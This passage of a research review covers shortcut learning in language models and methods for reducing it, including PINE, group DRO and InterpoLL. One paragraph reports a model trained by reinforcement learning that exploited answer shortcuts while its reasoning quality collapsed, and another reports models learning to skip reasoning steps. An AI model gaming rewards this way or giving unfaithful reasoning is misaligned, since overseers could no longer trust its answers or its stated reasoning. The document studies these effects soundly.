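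Claude Opus 4.6 had a p_A of 1.00, but it chose the demanding option in 18% of the cases that didn't require it, so its S was 0.82. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the highest S, at 0.88, while GPT-5.4 scored 0.61 and Llama 4 Scout 0.41. Human raters scored 0.87, though this is probably too high because Li and colleagues used the same ratings to select the scenarios. All ten models applied a nonexistent requirement more often than they missed a real one. Testing only questions like the original car wash question would have hidden most of these errors.

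### Confident answers based on a surname

A surface cue can also make a model confident about something it has never learned. Language models sometimes produce *hallucinations*, fluent statements that are false or unsupported. Many detection methods look for signs that the model is uncertain. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) showed that these methods fail when a strong correlation removes the uncertainty.

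Researchers created profiles of 20,000 fictional people with six attributes each, including birth city and employer. A person's surname determined an attribute with probability ρ; otherwise, it was random. They trained small models on 10,000 of the profiles and asked them about familiar and unfamiliar people. The detectors had to distinguish answers about familiar people from answers about unfamiliar ones.

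Suppose there are 100 possible birth cities. If ρ is 0, the surname gives no information, and a model should give each city a probability of 0.01 when the person is unfamiliar. For a person it has memorised, it can give the right city a probability close to 1, so the two cases are easy to distinguish. If ρ is 0.9, the surname alone justifies a probability of 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.901 for one city, and an answer about an unfamiliar person looks almost as certain as a memorised fact.

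As ρ increased, the detectors, including probes, became much less accurate. The same happened when Wang and colleagues added the profiles to the training of SmolLM2-1.7B, an existing language model. At higher ρ, training models to say "I don't know" about unfamiliar people also worked less well, and the models answered fewer questions about familiar people correctly. Results were similar when the researchers linked a person's profession to the phrasing of a question instead of a surname.

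In this experiment, a confident answer can be well calibrated. If unfamiliar people followed the same rule, guessing from the surname at a ρ of 0.9 would be right about 90% of the time. However, users can't tell from the model's confidence that it is guessing.

Wang and colleagues then tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions. To estimate how strongly each question's subject was associated with the model's answer, they divided the number of Wikipedia articles that mention both by the number that mention either. The models were more confident and gave more consistent answers when this overlap was high. For the two smaller models, most detectors were barely better than chance in the group with the highest overlap.

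In one case, the model was asked which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020, and it named the Association for Computing Machinery instead of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The term "computer scientist" had an overlap of 0.0785 with the wrong answer and 0.0099 with the right one. This fits the explanation, but the SimpleQA results as a whole are correlational. Subjects also appear together in articles because they are factually related, so a high overlap alone doesn't indicate a spurious correlation.

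### Do larger models rely less on surface cues?

Song and colleagues concluded in 2024 that larger models were at least as prone to shortcuts as smaller ones, and often more prone. The clearest evidence comes from Shortcut Suite's results for Llama 2. When the prompt included three solved examples, accuracy on pairs with misleading shared words was 75.3% for the 7-billion-parameter (7B) model, 48.5% for the 13B model and 3.6% for the 70B model. Without examples, the three models scored 40.0%, 42.2% and 40.7%, and the largest did better than the smallest on the other two kinds of overlap. Yuan and colleagues' conclusion that larger models rely more on shortcuts therefore holds clearly only for prompts with examples.

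One explanation in Song and colleagues' survey is that larger models learn more from the examples in a prompt, including any accidental patterns. But three random examples can't contain much of a pattern, so they may instead have strengthened a tendency the larger models already had.

Later experiments mostly found that size made little difference:

- When Shaib and colleagues used exact wording with a pattern from another subject area, OLMo-2 scored 0.42 with 1 billion parameters, 0.51 with 7 billion and 0.40 with 13 billion (2025). Size did help with paraphrases in the same subject area, where accuracy rose from 0.53 to 0.84.
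- In Wang and colleagues' experiment, stronger surname correlations harmed models of all sizes from 100 million to 1 billion parameters (2025). This range is far below the size of current commercial models.
- All four Qwen3 models that Li and colleagues tested, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, recommended walking to the car wash (2026).

Liu reports that identical labels affected larger models more strongly. But nearly all the models scored close to zero with those labels, so the larger gap for Qwen3-8B mainly reflects its higher accuracy with balanced labels.

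Newer generations of models seem to do better. In Shortcut Suite, GPT-4 scored 80.0% on misleading complete clauses when answering directly, twice GPT-3.5 Turbo's score. DeepSeek V4 Pro also did slightly better than DeepSeek R1 on Li and colleagues' pairs. These models differ in training as well as size, so we can't credit the gains to size alone.

### Does step-by-step reasoning help?

Reasoning can help a model discount a misleading cue, but it also gives the model more opportunity to use irrelevant information. In Shortcut Suite, reasoning raised the accuracy of Llama 2 13B on examples with misleading complete clauses from 0.8% to 41.7%, but lowered the accuracy of the 70B version on the same set.

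Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, found simple questions on which longer reasoning lowered accuracy. A typical prompt says that you have an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant probability statements or computer code, and asks how many fruits you have. The answer is always 2. The researchers varied how much reasoning they requested from each model. In a separate comparison, they generated five answers to each question and sorted them by length.

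| Model | Irrelevant maths | Irrelevant code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Fell from nearly 100% to about 85–90% with more reasoning | Fell from nearly 100% to about 80% |
| OpenAI o3 | Mostly stable | Improved when asked to reason more |
| DeepSeek R1 | Fell from 70% to 30% between the shortest and longest answers with five distractors | Mostly stable |

The evidence that longer reasoning lowers accuracy is strongest for Claude Opus 4, because its accuracy fell when the researchers asked for more reasoning. DeepSeek R1's large drop appeared only when they sorted answers by length. That is weaker evidence, because a model may write more when it is already confused, and the confusion could be what causes the errors.

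OpenAI's o3 was less accurate when a question resembled a famous paradox, and its accuracy improved when additional distractors made the resemblance less obvious. Gema and colleagues suggest that o3 treated the familiar framing as a sign of a difficult problem. Longer reasoning did not reduce accuracy on standard arithmetic tests.

*Lost in the Noise* (2026) also sorted answers by length. Without distractors, longer reasoning was associated with higher accuracy on two of four benchmarks, but when misleading distractors were added, it was associated with lower accuracy on all four for every model tested. As before, the length of the reasoning may not have caused the difference in accuracy.

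Li and colleagues tested each model only with its default reasoning settings, so their results don't settle the question. DeepSeek R1, which reasons before answering, scored only 57.8% on questions where an object had to be at the destination, but it had the second-highest S on the paired scenarios. Testing the same models on those pairs with and without reasoning would answer the question more directly.

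The effect of reasoning also depends on what training rewards. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) describes a model trained by reinforcement learning on questions about story characters' beliefs, many of which it could answer with a shortcut. A judge model's rating of how logical its reasoning was fell from 4.5 to 1.0 out of 10. In a small arithmetic experiment, *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) found that models were more likely to skip an intermediate step when one number gave away the result, as in multiplication by zero. Skipping the step is harmless in that case, but a model that learns to do this may also skip steps it needs.

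## What reduces reliance on shortcuts, and at what cost?

Some training methods raise accuracy on anti-shortcut examples by more than ten points while lowering ordinary accuracy by only a point or two. But most methods target a shortcut that someone has already identified, and removing it can leave another in place or create a new one. Some methods apply only to position bias, some need labels beforehand for the groups of examples that a shortcut affects, and others have neither limitation.

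If a model relies on position and can be retrained, developers can balance where answers appear in the training data or train the model alongside a fixed bias model, as in the retriever and SQuAD experiments. Other methods change how a model that is already trained processes its input.

### Making document order irrelevant

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, changed how the causal mask and the positional encoding work so that the order of the documents in a prompt can't affect the answer. Their method, PINE, needs no training. It makes three changes in every attention head of every layer:

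1. Each document's tokens can attend to all the other documents, including later ones. Within a document, the causal mask stays in place.
2. The model calculates how strongly the tokens of each document would attend to every other document without positional encoding. The result is an importance score for each pair of documents.
3. The scores determine the positions that the positional encoding uses. When the model updates a document, that document counts as the last one, and the others stand closer to it the more important they are to it.

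Suppose a prompt contains documents A, B and C, and B is more important to A than C is. When the model updates A, it uses the order C, B, A, however the user arranged them. The same reasoning applies to B, to C and to the text after the documents, so the first layer's results don't depend on the original order. The second layer therefore starts from the same vectors whatever the original order, and the same is true of each later layer, so the answer doesn't depend on that order either.

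This guarantees that the answer is consistent, but it can still be wrong. The 2024 version of *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* tests PINE on RewardBench, a set of response pairs in which one response is better. The table shows the six largest judges' percentage accuracy on the reasoning pairs. The third column of figures is the average of the first two.

| Judge | Better response first | Better response second | Average | Shuffled | PINE |
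|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 80.3 | 66.0 | 73.2 | 65.3 | 73.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 87.8 | 80.3 | 84.1 | 78.9 | 87.6 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 78.3 | 73.6 | 76.0 | 66.8 | 76.7 |
| Qwen1.5 72B | 83.0 | 68.7 | 75.9 | 68.2 | 69.0 |
| Qwen1.5 110B | 90.0 | 73.0 | 81.5 | 78.0 | 86.2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 93.7 | 76.0 | 84.9 | 85.5 | 91.3 |

PINE beat the shuffled score for all six judges, in four cases by 8 to 10 points. The settings removed random choice, so a judge's score on shuffled pairs should be close to the average of its scores for the two orders. But four of the six judges, puzzlingly, scored lower on shuffled pairs than with either order. Compared with the average for the two orders, PINE's effect ranges from a 7-point loss to a 6-point gain.

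On questions about Wikipedia passages, Llama 3 70B with PINE scored 1.2 points above its average over positions when the prompt had 10 documents, but 2.0 points below it when the prompt had 20. PINE also took about twice as long as ordinary processing for pairs of responses and about eight times as long for 20 documents, although Wang and colleagues had not optimised the code. Judging a pair of responses in both orders is simpler and takes about as long as PINE. On the reasoning pairs, Llama 3 8B scored 69.0% with that method and 73.4% with PINE.

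### Weakening the position signal

Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigate Position Bias in LLMs via Scaling a Single Hidden States Channel*, intervened in a much smaller part of the model. A token's vector inside a large model has thousands of entries, called channels. Yu and colleagues found channels whose values rise or fall steadily with the token's position. These values depend mainly on the causal mask. Preventing some tokens from attending to earlier ones changed them sharply, while changing the positions used by the positional encoding had little effect.

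Their method has three steps:

1. Run the model on 2,000 random strings, average the results and keep the ten channels that follow position most smoothly.
2. Multiply each of these channels by a factor of 0.5, 0, −0.5 or −1, and choose the channel and factor that work best on 100 key–value lookups. A factor of 0 erases the channel's value, and a negative factor reverses its sign.
3. Apply that factor in the model's middle layers, but only when calculating attention from the last token.

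The search takes about ten minutes. Yu and colleagues tested eight models with 7 to 30 billion parameters on Wikipedia questions with 20 documents and on lookups among 140 key–value pairs. On the Wikipedia questions, average accuracy across positions rose by 1.4 to 9.3 percentage points in all eight models. On the lookups, it rose by 8 to 15.2 points in six models and stayed the same in one, but fell from 71.0% to 53.9% in Llama 2 13B.

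The method used key–value lookups to choose the channel, so the Wikipedia results are better evidence that it transfers to new data. In those results, part of the effect is a shift in performance from one position to another. Vicuna 7B lost 6.6 points when the answer was in the first document and gained 7.8 when it was in the last. On LongBench, a set of 16 varied long-input tasks, the models' averages rose by at most 1.3 points, and none fell.

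For Llama 2 7B, the method raised the running time from 22 to 32 minutes on the lookups and from 14 to 15 minutes on the Wikipedia questions. Yu and colleagues note that newer models such as Qwen2.5 are already nearly perfect on lookups like these, so the method has less to improve there. They didn't test it on harder cases, such as a maths problem surrounded by other maths problems.

An earlier method corrects the attention weights directly. Hsieh, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *Found in the Middle*, assumed that the attention a document receives at position k is roughly a sum of two parts:

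$$\text{attention}(\text{document}, k) = \text{relevance}(\text{document}) + \text{bias}(k)$$

The method estimates position bias by putting the same dummy document in each position and recording how much attention it receives. Suppose the first document receives 7 units of attention and a middle document receives 5, while the dummy receives 6 and 2 in those positions. Subtracting the dummy's attention leaves 1 for the first document and 3 for the middle one. The method then redistributes attention among the documents according to these corrected values, keeping the total the same.

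Hsieh and colleagues tested two 7-billion-parameter models on two sets of questions with 10 or 20 documents. The correction improved accuracy in 22 of 24 cases, and by 6 to 15 points when the answer was in the middle. It requires extra runs of the model, in proportion to the number of documents. The assumption of a simple sum is only approximately true. If it held exactly, the difference in attention between two documents would be the same at every position, but the differences at one position had a rank correlation of 0.76 with those at another.

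### When order carries meaning

These methods work the same way whether or not position matters to the task. PINE keeps the word order within each document, because otherwise the model couldn't distinguish "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog". But the user has to decide what counts as a document. If the documents are successive versions of a contract and the question is about the latest one, PINE removes the only clue to their order unless the texts include dates. The same problem arises when the documents are turns in a conversation or steps in a proof, or when the user asks for the second-to-last item in a list.

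Hsieh and colleagues point out that a preference for certain positions can also be useful when important content tends to appear there. On FEVER, for example, it helped the retrievers trained on the beginnings of documents.

Yu and colleagues tested whether scaling a channel makes models worse at putting events from a long text in chronological order. With the scaling, three models scored the same or about one point higher. However, they had scored only 19% to 28% without it, so the test might not have detected much damage. The models' scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, changed by less than a point.

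### Training for the worst group

If each training example has a label for the group it belongs to, a developer can train a model to do well on its worst group instead of on average. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, used this method, known as group DRO, for several kinds of shortcut. In natural language inference, they formed six groups by combining the three possible answers with the presence or absence of a negation. Training then looks for the parameters θ that minimise the highest average loss in any group:

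$$\min_\theta \; \max_g \; \frac{1}{n_g} \sum_{i \in g} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Here n_g is the number of examples in group g, and ℓ is the loss on an example with input x_i and answer y_i. Suppose a shortcut works for 90% of the training examples and fails for the other 10%, and training could produce either of two models:

| Model | Loss where the shortcut works | Loss where it fails | Average loss | Worst-group loss |
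|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on the shortcut | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.24 | 1.5 |
| Mostly follows the intended rule | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.31 | 0.4 |

Ordinary training favours the first model because its average loss is lower. Worst-group training favours the second.

This method can fail when a large network memorises the training data. Once the training loss is close to zero in every group, ordinary and worst-group training no longer favour different models. When Sagawa and colleagues trained BERT on MultiNLI until it fitted almost every example, its test accuracy on the worst group was 65.7% with ordinary training and 66.4% with worst-group training. When they stopped training early, worst-group training raised that accuracy from 66.0% to 77.7% but lowered average accuracy from 82.8% to 81.4%.

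The groups have to match the shortcut. Groups based on negation don't directly discourage a model from relying on words the two sentences share. Someone also has to label the groups, and some groups may be small. In the MultiNLI experiment, only 1,521 of 206,175 training examples contained a negation and had a second sentence that followed from the first.

### Finding hard examples without group labels

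A small model that relies on a shortcut will tend to get the anti-shortcut examples wrong. Its errors can therefore identify those examples when nobody knows what the shortcut is. *InterpoLated Learning*, or InterpoLL, which Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025) introduced, uses these errors in four steps:

1. Train a small auxiliary model in the usual way. Examples it gets right form the majority, and examples it gets wrong form the minority.
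2. While training the main model, pair each majority example with a random minority example that has the same answer.
3. Mix the two examples' vectors, giving the minority example a random weight between 0 and 0.5.
4. Train the main model to predict the shared answer from the mixture. Minority examples remain unmixed.

If z_i is the vector of the majority example, z_j that of the minority example and λ the random weight, the mixture is

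$$z = (1-\lambda)\, z_i + \lambda\, z_j$$

Suppose one entry of the vector represents word overlap and is 1 in the majority example and −1 in the minority one, while another represents the meaning that determines the answer and is 1 in both. With λ = 0.25, the mixture's word-overlap entry is 0.5 and its meaning entry is still 1, so word overlap becomes a weaker guide to the answer.

Korakakis and colleagues compared this method with others by training BERT on MultiNLI, FEVER and QQP, a set of question pairs, some of which have the same meaning. The table gives average percentage accuracy across the three tasks. The anti-shortcut sets include HANS, and the stress tests are a separate collection.

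| Training method | Ordinary tests | Anti-shortcut sets | Stress tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.8 | 50.7 | 63.1 |
| Product of experts | 86.5 | 61.0 | 63.1 |
| Train twice, with more weight on the first model's errors | 86.8 | 62.2 | 64.2 |
| Worst-group | 87.1 | 63.2 | 64.7 |
| InterpoLL | 87.4 | 67.1 | 68.9 |

The older methods gained more than 10 points on the anti-shortcut sets but at most 1.6 on the stress tests, so their benefits were largely limited to the shortcuts they targeted. InterpoLL improved results on both. It also raised the average on GLUE-X, which tests models on data from sources not used in training, from 69.3% to 72.4%. Three older methods that don't need group labels reached at most 69.9%. Training on MultiNLI with InterpoLL took five hours instead of four.

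InterpoLL also helped larger models. For T5 with 3 billion parameters, it raised mean accuracy across five test sets from 70.8% to 77.3%. Its effect on average accuracy within a dataset varied. On a collection of abusive messages, it raised minority-group accuracy from 35.6% to 61.2% but lowered average accuracy from 81.3% to 78.8%.

Raising the maximum mixing weight from 0.5 to 1 sharply lowered the method's accuracy on MultiNLI and HANS. A developer who doesn't know the shortcut has no dataset like HANS for tuning this maximum, although 0.5 worked on all the datasets tested.

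Korakakis and colleagues also used probes to measure how easily they could extract three shortcut features from the trained models, with a higher score meaning easier extraction. For word overlap, the score was 2.9 after ordinary training, 3.9 with a product of experts and 2.7 with InterpoLL. The difference between ordinary training and InterpoLL is within the variation between runs, so InterpoLL changed how the models answered without clearly removing the shortcut features. The models may just rely on them less, and it is unclear whether further training on skewed data would bring the shortcut back.

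With wrong labels on 5% of the training examples, accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI pairs was 64.8% for InterpoLL, 41.8% for ordinary training and 35.9% for worst-group training. The drop from 84.9% to 41.8% for ordinary training is surprisingly large for so few wrong labels, so this result needs to be replicated.

Weakening a shortcut may not help in every task, because the two-layer networks in Chou and Hoang's experiments learned the intended rule more often when the shortcut was strong.

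### Removing part of what fine-tuning changed

Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, tried to remove shortcuts after *fine-tuning*, the additional training that adapts a model to a task. They subtracted the original weights from the fine-tuned ones and decomposed the difference into simple components, ordered from largest to smallest:

$$W_{\text{fine-tuned}} - W_{\text{original}} = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

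Here σ_i is the size of component i, and the vectors u_i and v_i give its direction. The method keeps only the largest 5% to 20% of the components and adds them back to the original weights. The hypothesis is that fine-tuning stores broad patterns of the task in the large components and less consistent patterns, such as shortcuts, in the small ones.

Across three models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and four classification tasks, the gap in accuracy between groups where the shortcut works and groups where it fails shrank by 23% to 68%. Accuracy fell by less than 2 points. On one of the tasks, keeping random components or only the smallest ones worked less well, which suggests that the order of the components matters.

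Applying the method requires no group labels, but Sun and Troitskii needed them to choose how many components to keep, because they picked the setting that reduced the gap most. They also measured accuracy on test sets with equal groups, so the effect on ordinary accuracy is unclear. Part of the improvement may come simply from moving the model back towards its state before fine-tuning.

A further experiment shows when the method can't separate a shortcut from the task. Sun and Troitskii added a marker to every negative film review in the training data, so that fine-tuning could rely on the marker alone. Removing components then raised accuracy from about 51% to 87%, but only by undoing the fine-tuning, which returned the model to its original accuracy.

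### Training on counterfactual examples

Another remedy adds edited copies of training examples, called *counterfactual examples*, in which the cue stays the same but the right answer changes. An original example might pair "Two people in the choir are singing" with "Nobody in the choir is singing", which contradicts it. If an editor changes the first sentence to "Everyone in the choir is silent", the second sentence follows from the first, although it still contains the cue "nobody".

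Suppose a word appears in 100 sentence pairs, of which 90 are contradictions and 10 are not. Adding a copy of each pair, edited to reverse whether it is a contradiction while keeping the word, adds 10 contradictions and 90 non-contradictions. The word then appears in 100 pairs of each kind and no longer predicts contradiction.

Language models can now write such copies. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) first finds the two-word phrases most strongly linked to an answer. A language model then makes small edits to the first sentence of pairs containing these phrases so that the answer changes. Several other models check whether the result is natural and has the intended answer. This reduces the need for human writers, but it addresses only cues that the phrase search can find. It could also introduce new cues,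 since language models leave their own in the sentence pairs they write.

Minimal edits that change an example's correct answer address one cue at a time. *CoBA* (2025) does not require minimal edits and is designed to reduce several spurious correlations at once, including gender bias.

### Changing the cue at test time

Editing inputs can also reduce reliance on shortcuts without further training. Matton and colleagues made a version of each input for every possible value of a known cue, kept the rest the same, and averaged the model's predictions across these versions. Judging two responses in both orders and averaging the results is a simple case of this method.

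One task was to tell from a biography whether someone was an attorney or a paralegal. Suppose that 95% of the attorneys in the training data are men and 95% of the paralegals are women, and that the rest of a biography gives an 80% probability, or odds of 4 to 1, that the person is an attorney. A model that has learned the correlation with gender multiplies those odds by 19 (0.95/0.05) if the biography describes a man and divides them by 19 if it describes a woman, which gives probabilities of 0.987 and 0.174. Averaging the two predictions gives 0.58 whichever version the user supplies.

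The average no longer depends on gender, but it is below the correct probability of 0.8. Matton and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, equal weights still rank examples correctly. The ideal weight for each cue value is its share of the training texts with the same relevant content. In this example the weights are 0.77 and 0.23, which give 0.77 × 0.987 + 0.23 × 0.174 = 0.80. The training data are often unavailable, so one version of the method estimates these weights from the probability that the model assigns to each edited text. Another version tests whether these estimates seem reliable and uses equal weights if they don't.

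The second task was to tell whether a solution to a maths problem was correct when the prompt also contained the user's opinion. Matton and colleagues fine-tuned six models on data with a strong link between the cue and the answer, then reversed the link in the test data. They measured how often a model rated a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing would score 0.5. The table gives averages for models fine-tuned only on the answers.

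| Task | Without averaging | With averaging | Fine-tuned on balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths solutions | 0.077 | 0.676 | 0.791 |
| Biographies | 0.378 | 0.945 | 0.945 |

Without any fine-tuning, the models scored 0.113 on the maths task, so they were strongly influenced by the user's opinion. Averaging raised the maths score to 0.609, but raised the score on the biographies only from 0.762 to 0.792.

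A test that reverses the link between the cue and the answer favours methods that remove the cue. If the link had stayed as it was in training, a model that followed the cue would have been right 95% of the time, and averaging would have lowered accuracy on the maths task. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on whether the developer expects the link to hold in use.

The method needs one prediction for each value of the cue, three for the maths task and two for the biographies. It also needs an accurate way to edit the cue. A fixed rule could insert the opinions, but Matton and colleagues used Claude Opus to change the gender in the biographies. With equal weights, the method doesn't require access to a model's internals, so it could work with closed models that provide answer probabilities. Matton and colleagues tested models with up to 12 billion parameters, and Sun and Troitskii tested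 models with up to 7 billion, so it is unclear how much either method would help the largest current models.

### When another shortcut takes over

An edit intended to remove one shortcut can strengthen another. This can happen with *reward models*, which score responses during the training of chatbots. If an editor improves an answer by adding a missing fact, the better answer is also longer, and many such pairs of original and edited answers could teach the reward model to prefer length.

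*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) adds training pairs that should end in a tie. When one answer is longer than another because it includes an extra useful fact, the method also places both answers after an unrelated question, where the fact is no longer useful. The answers still differ in length, so training the reward model on a tie discourages it from rewarding length.

Wang and colleagues encountered a similar problem while designing PINE. In early experiments, they added up the attention between two documents without adjusting for length. Longer documents received higher importance scores because they had more tokens, so a length bias replaced the position bias. They corrected this by dividing the total by the number of tokens in the document receiving the attention.

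Correcting one shortcut may help little if another matters more. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions where they tended to choose well-known options. Correcting for preferred answer letters raised accuracy by less than 2 points, while correcting for popularity raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 42.0% to 76.1%. Prompts that warned the models about the popularity bias had only small and inconsistent effects on their own.

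Larger models were more accurate on these questions but hardly less biased. From the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to the 32-billion-parameter one, accuracy rose from 37.4% to 57.8%, while popularity bias, measured as a correlation, fell only from 0.895 to 0.845.
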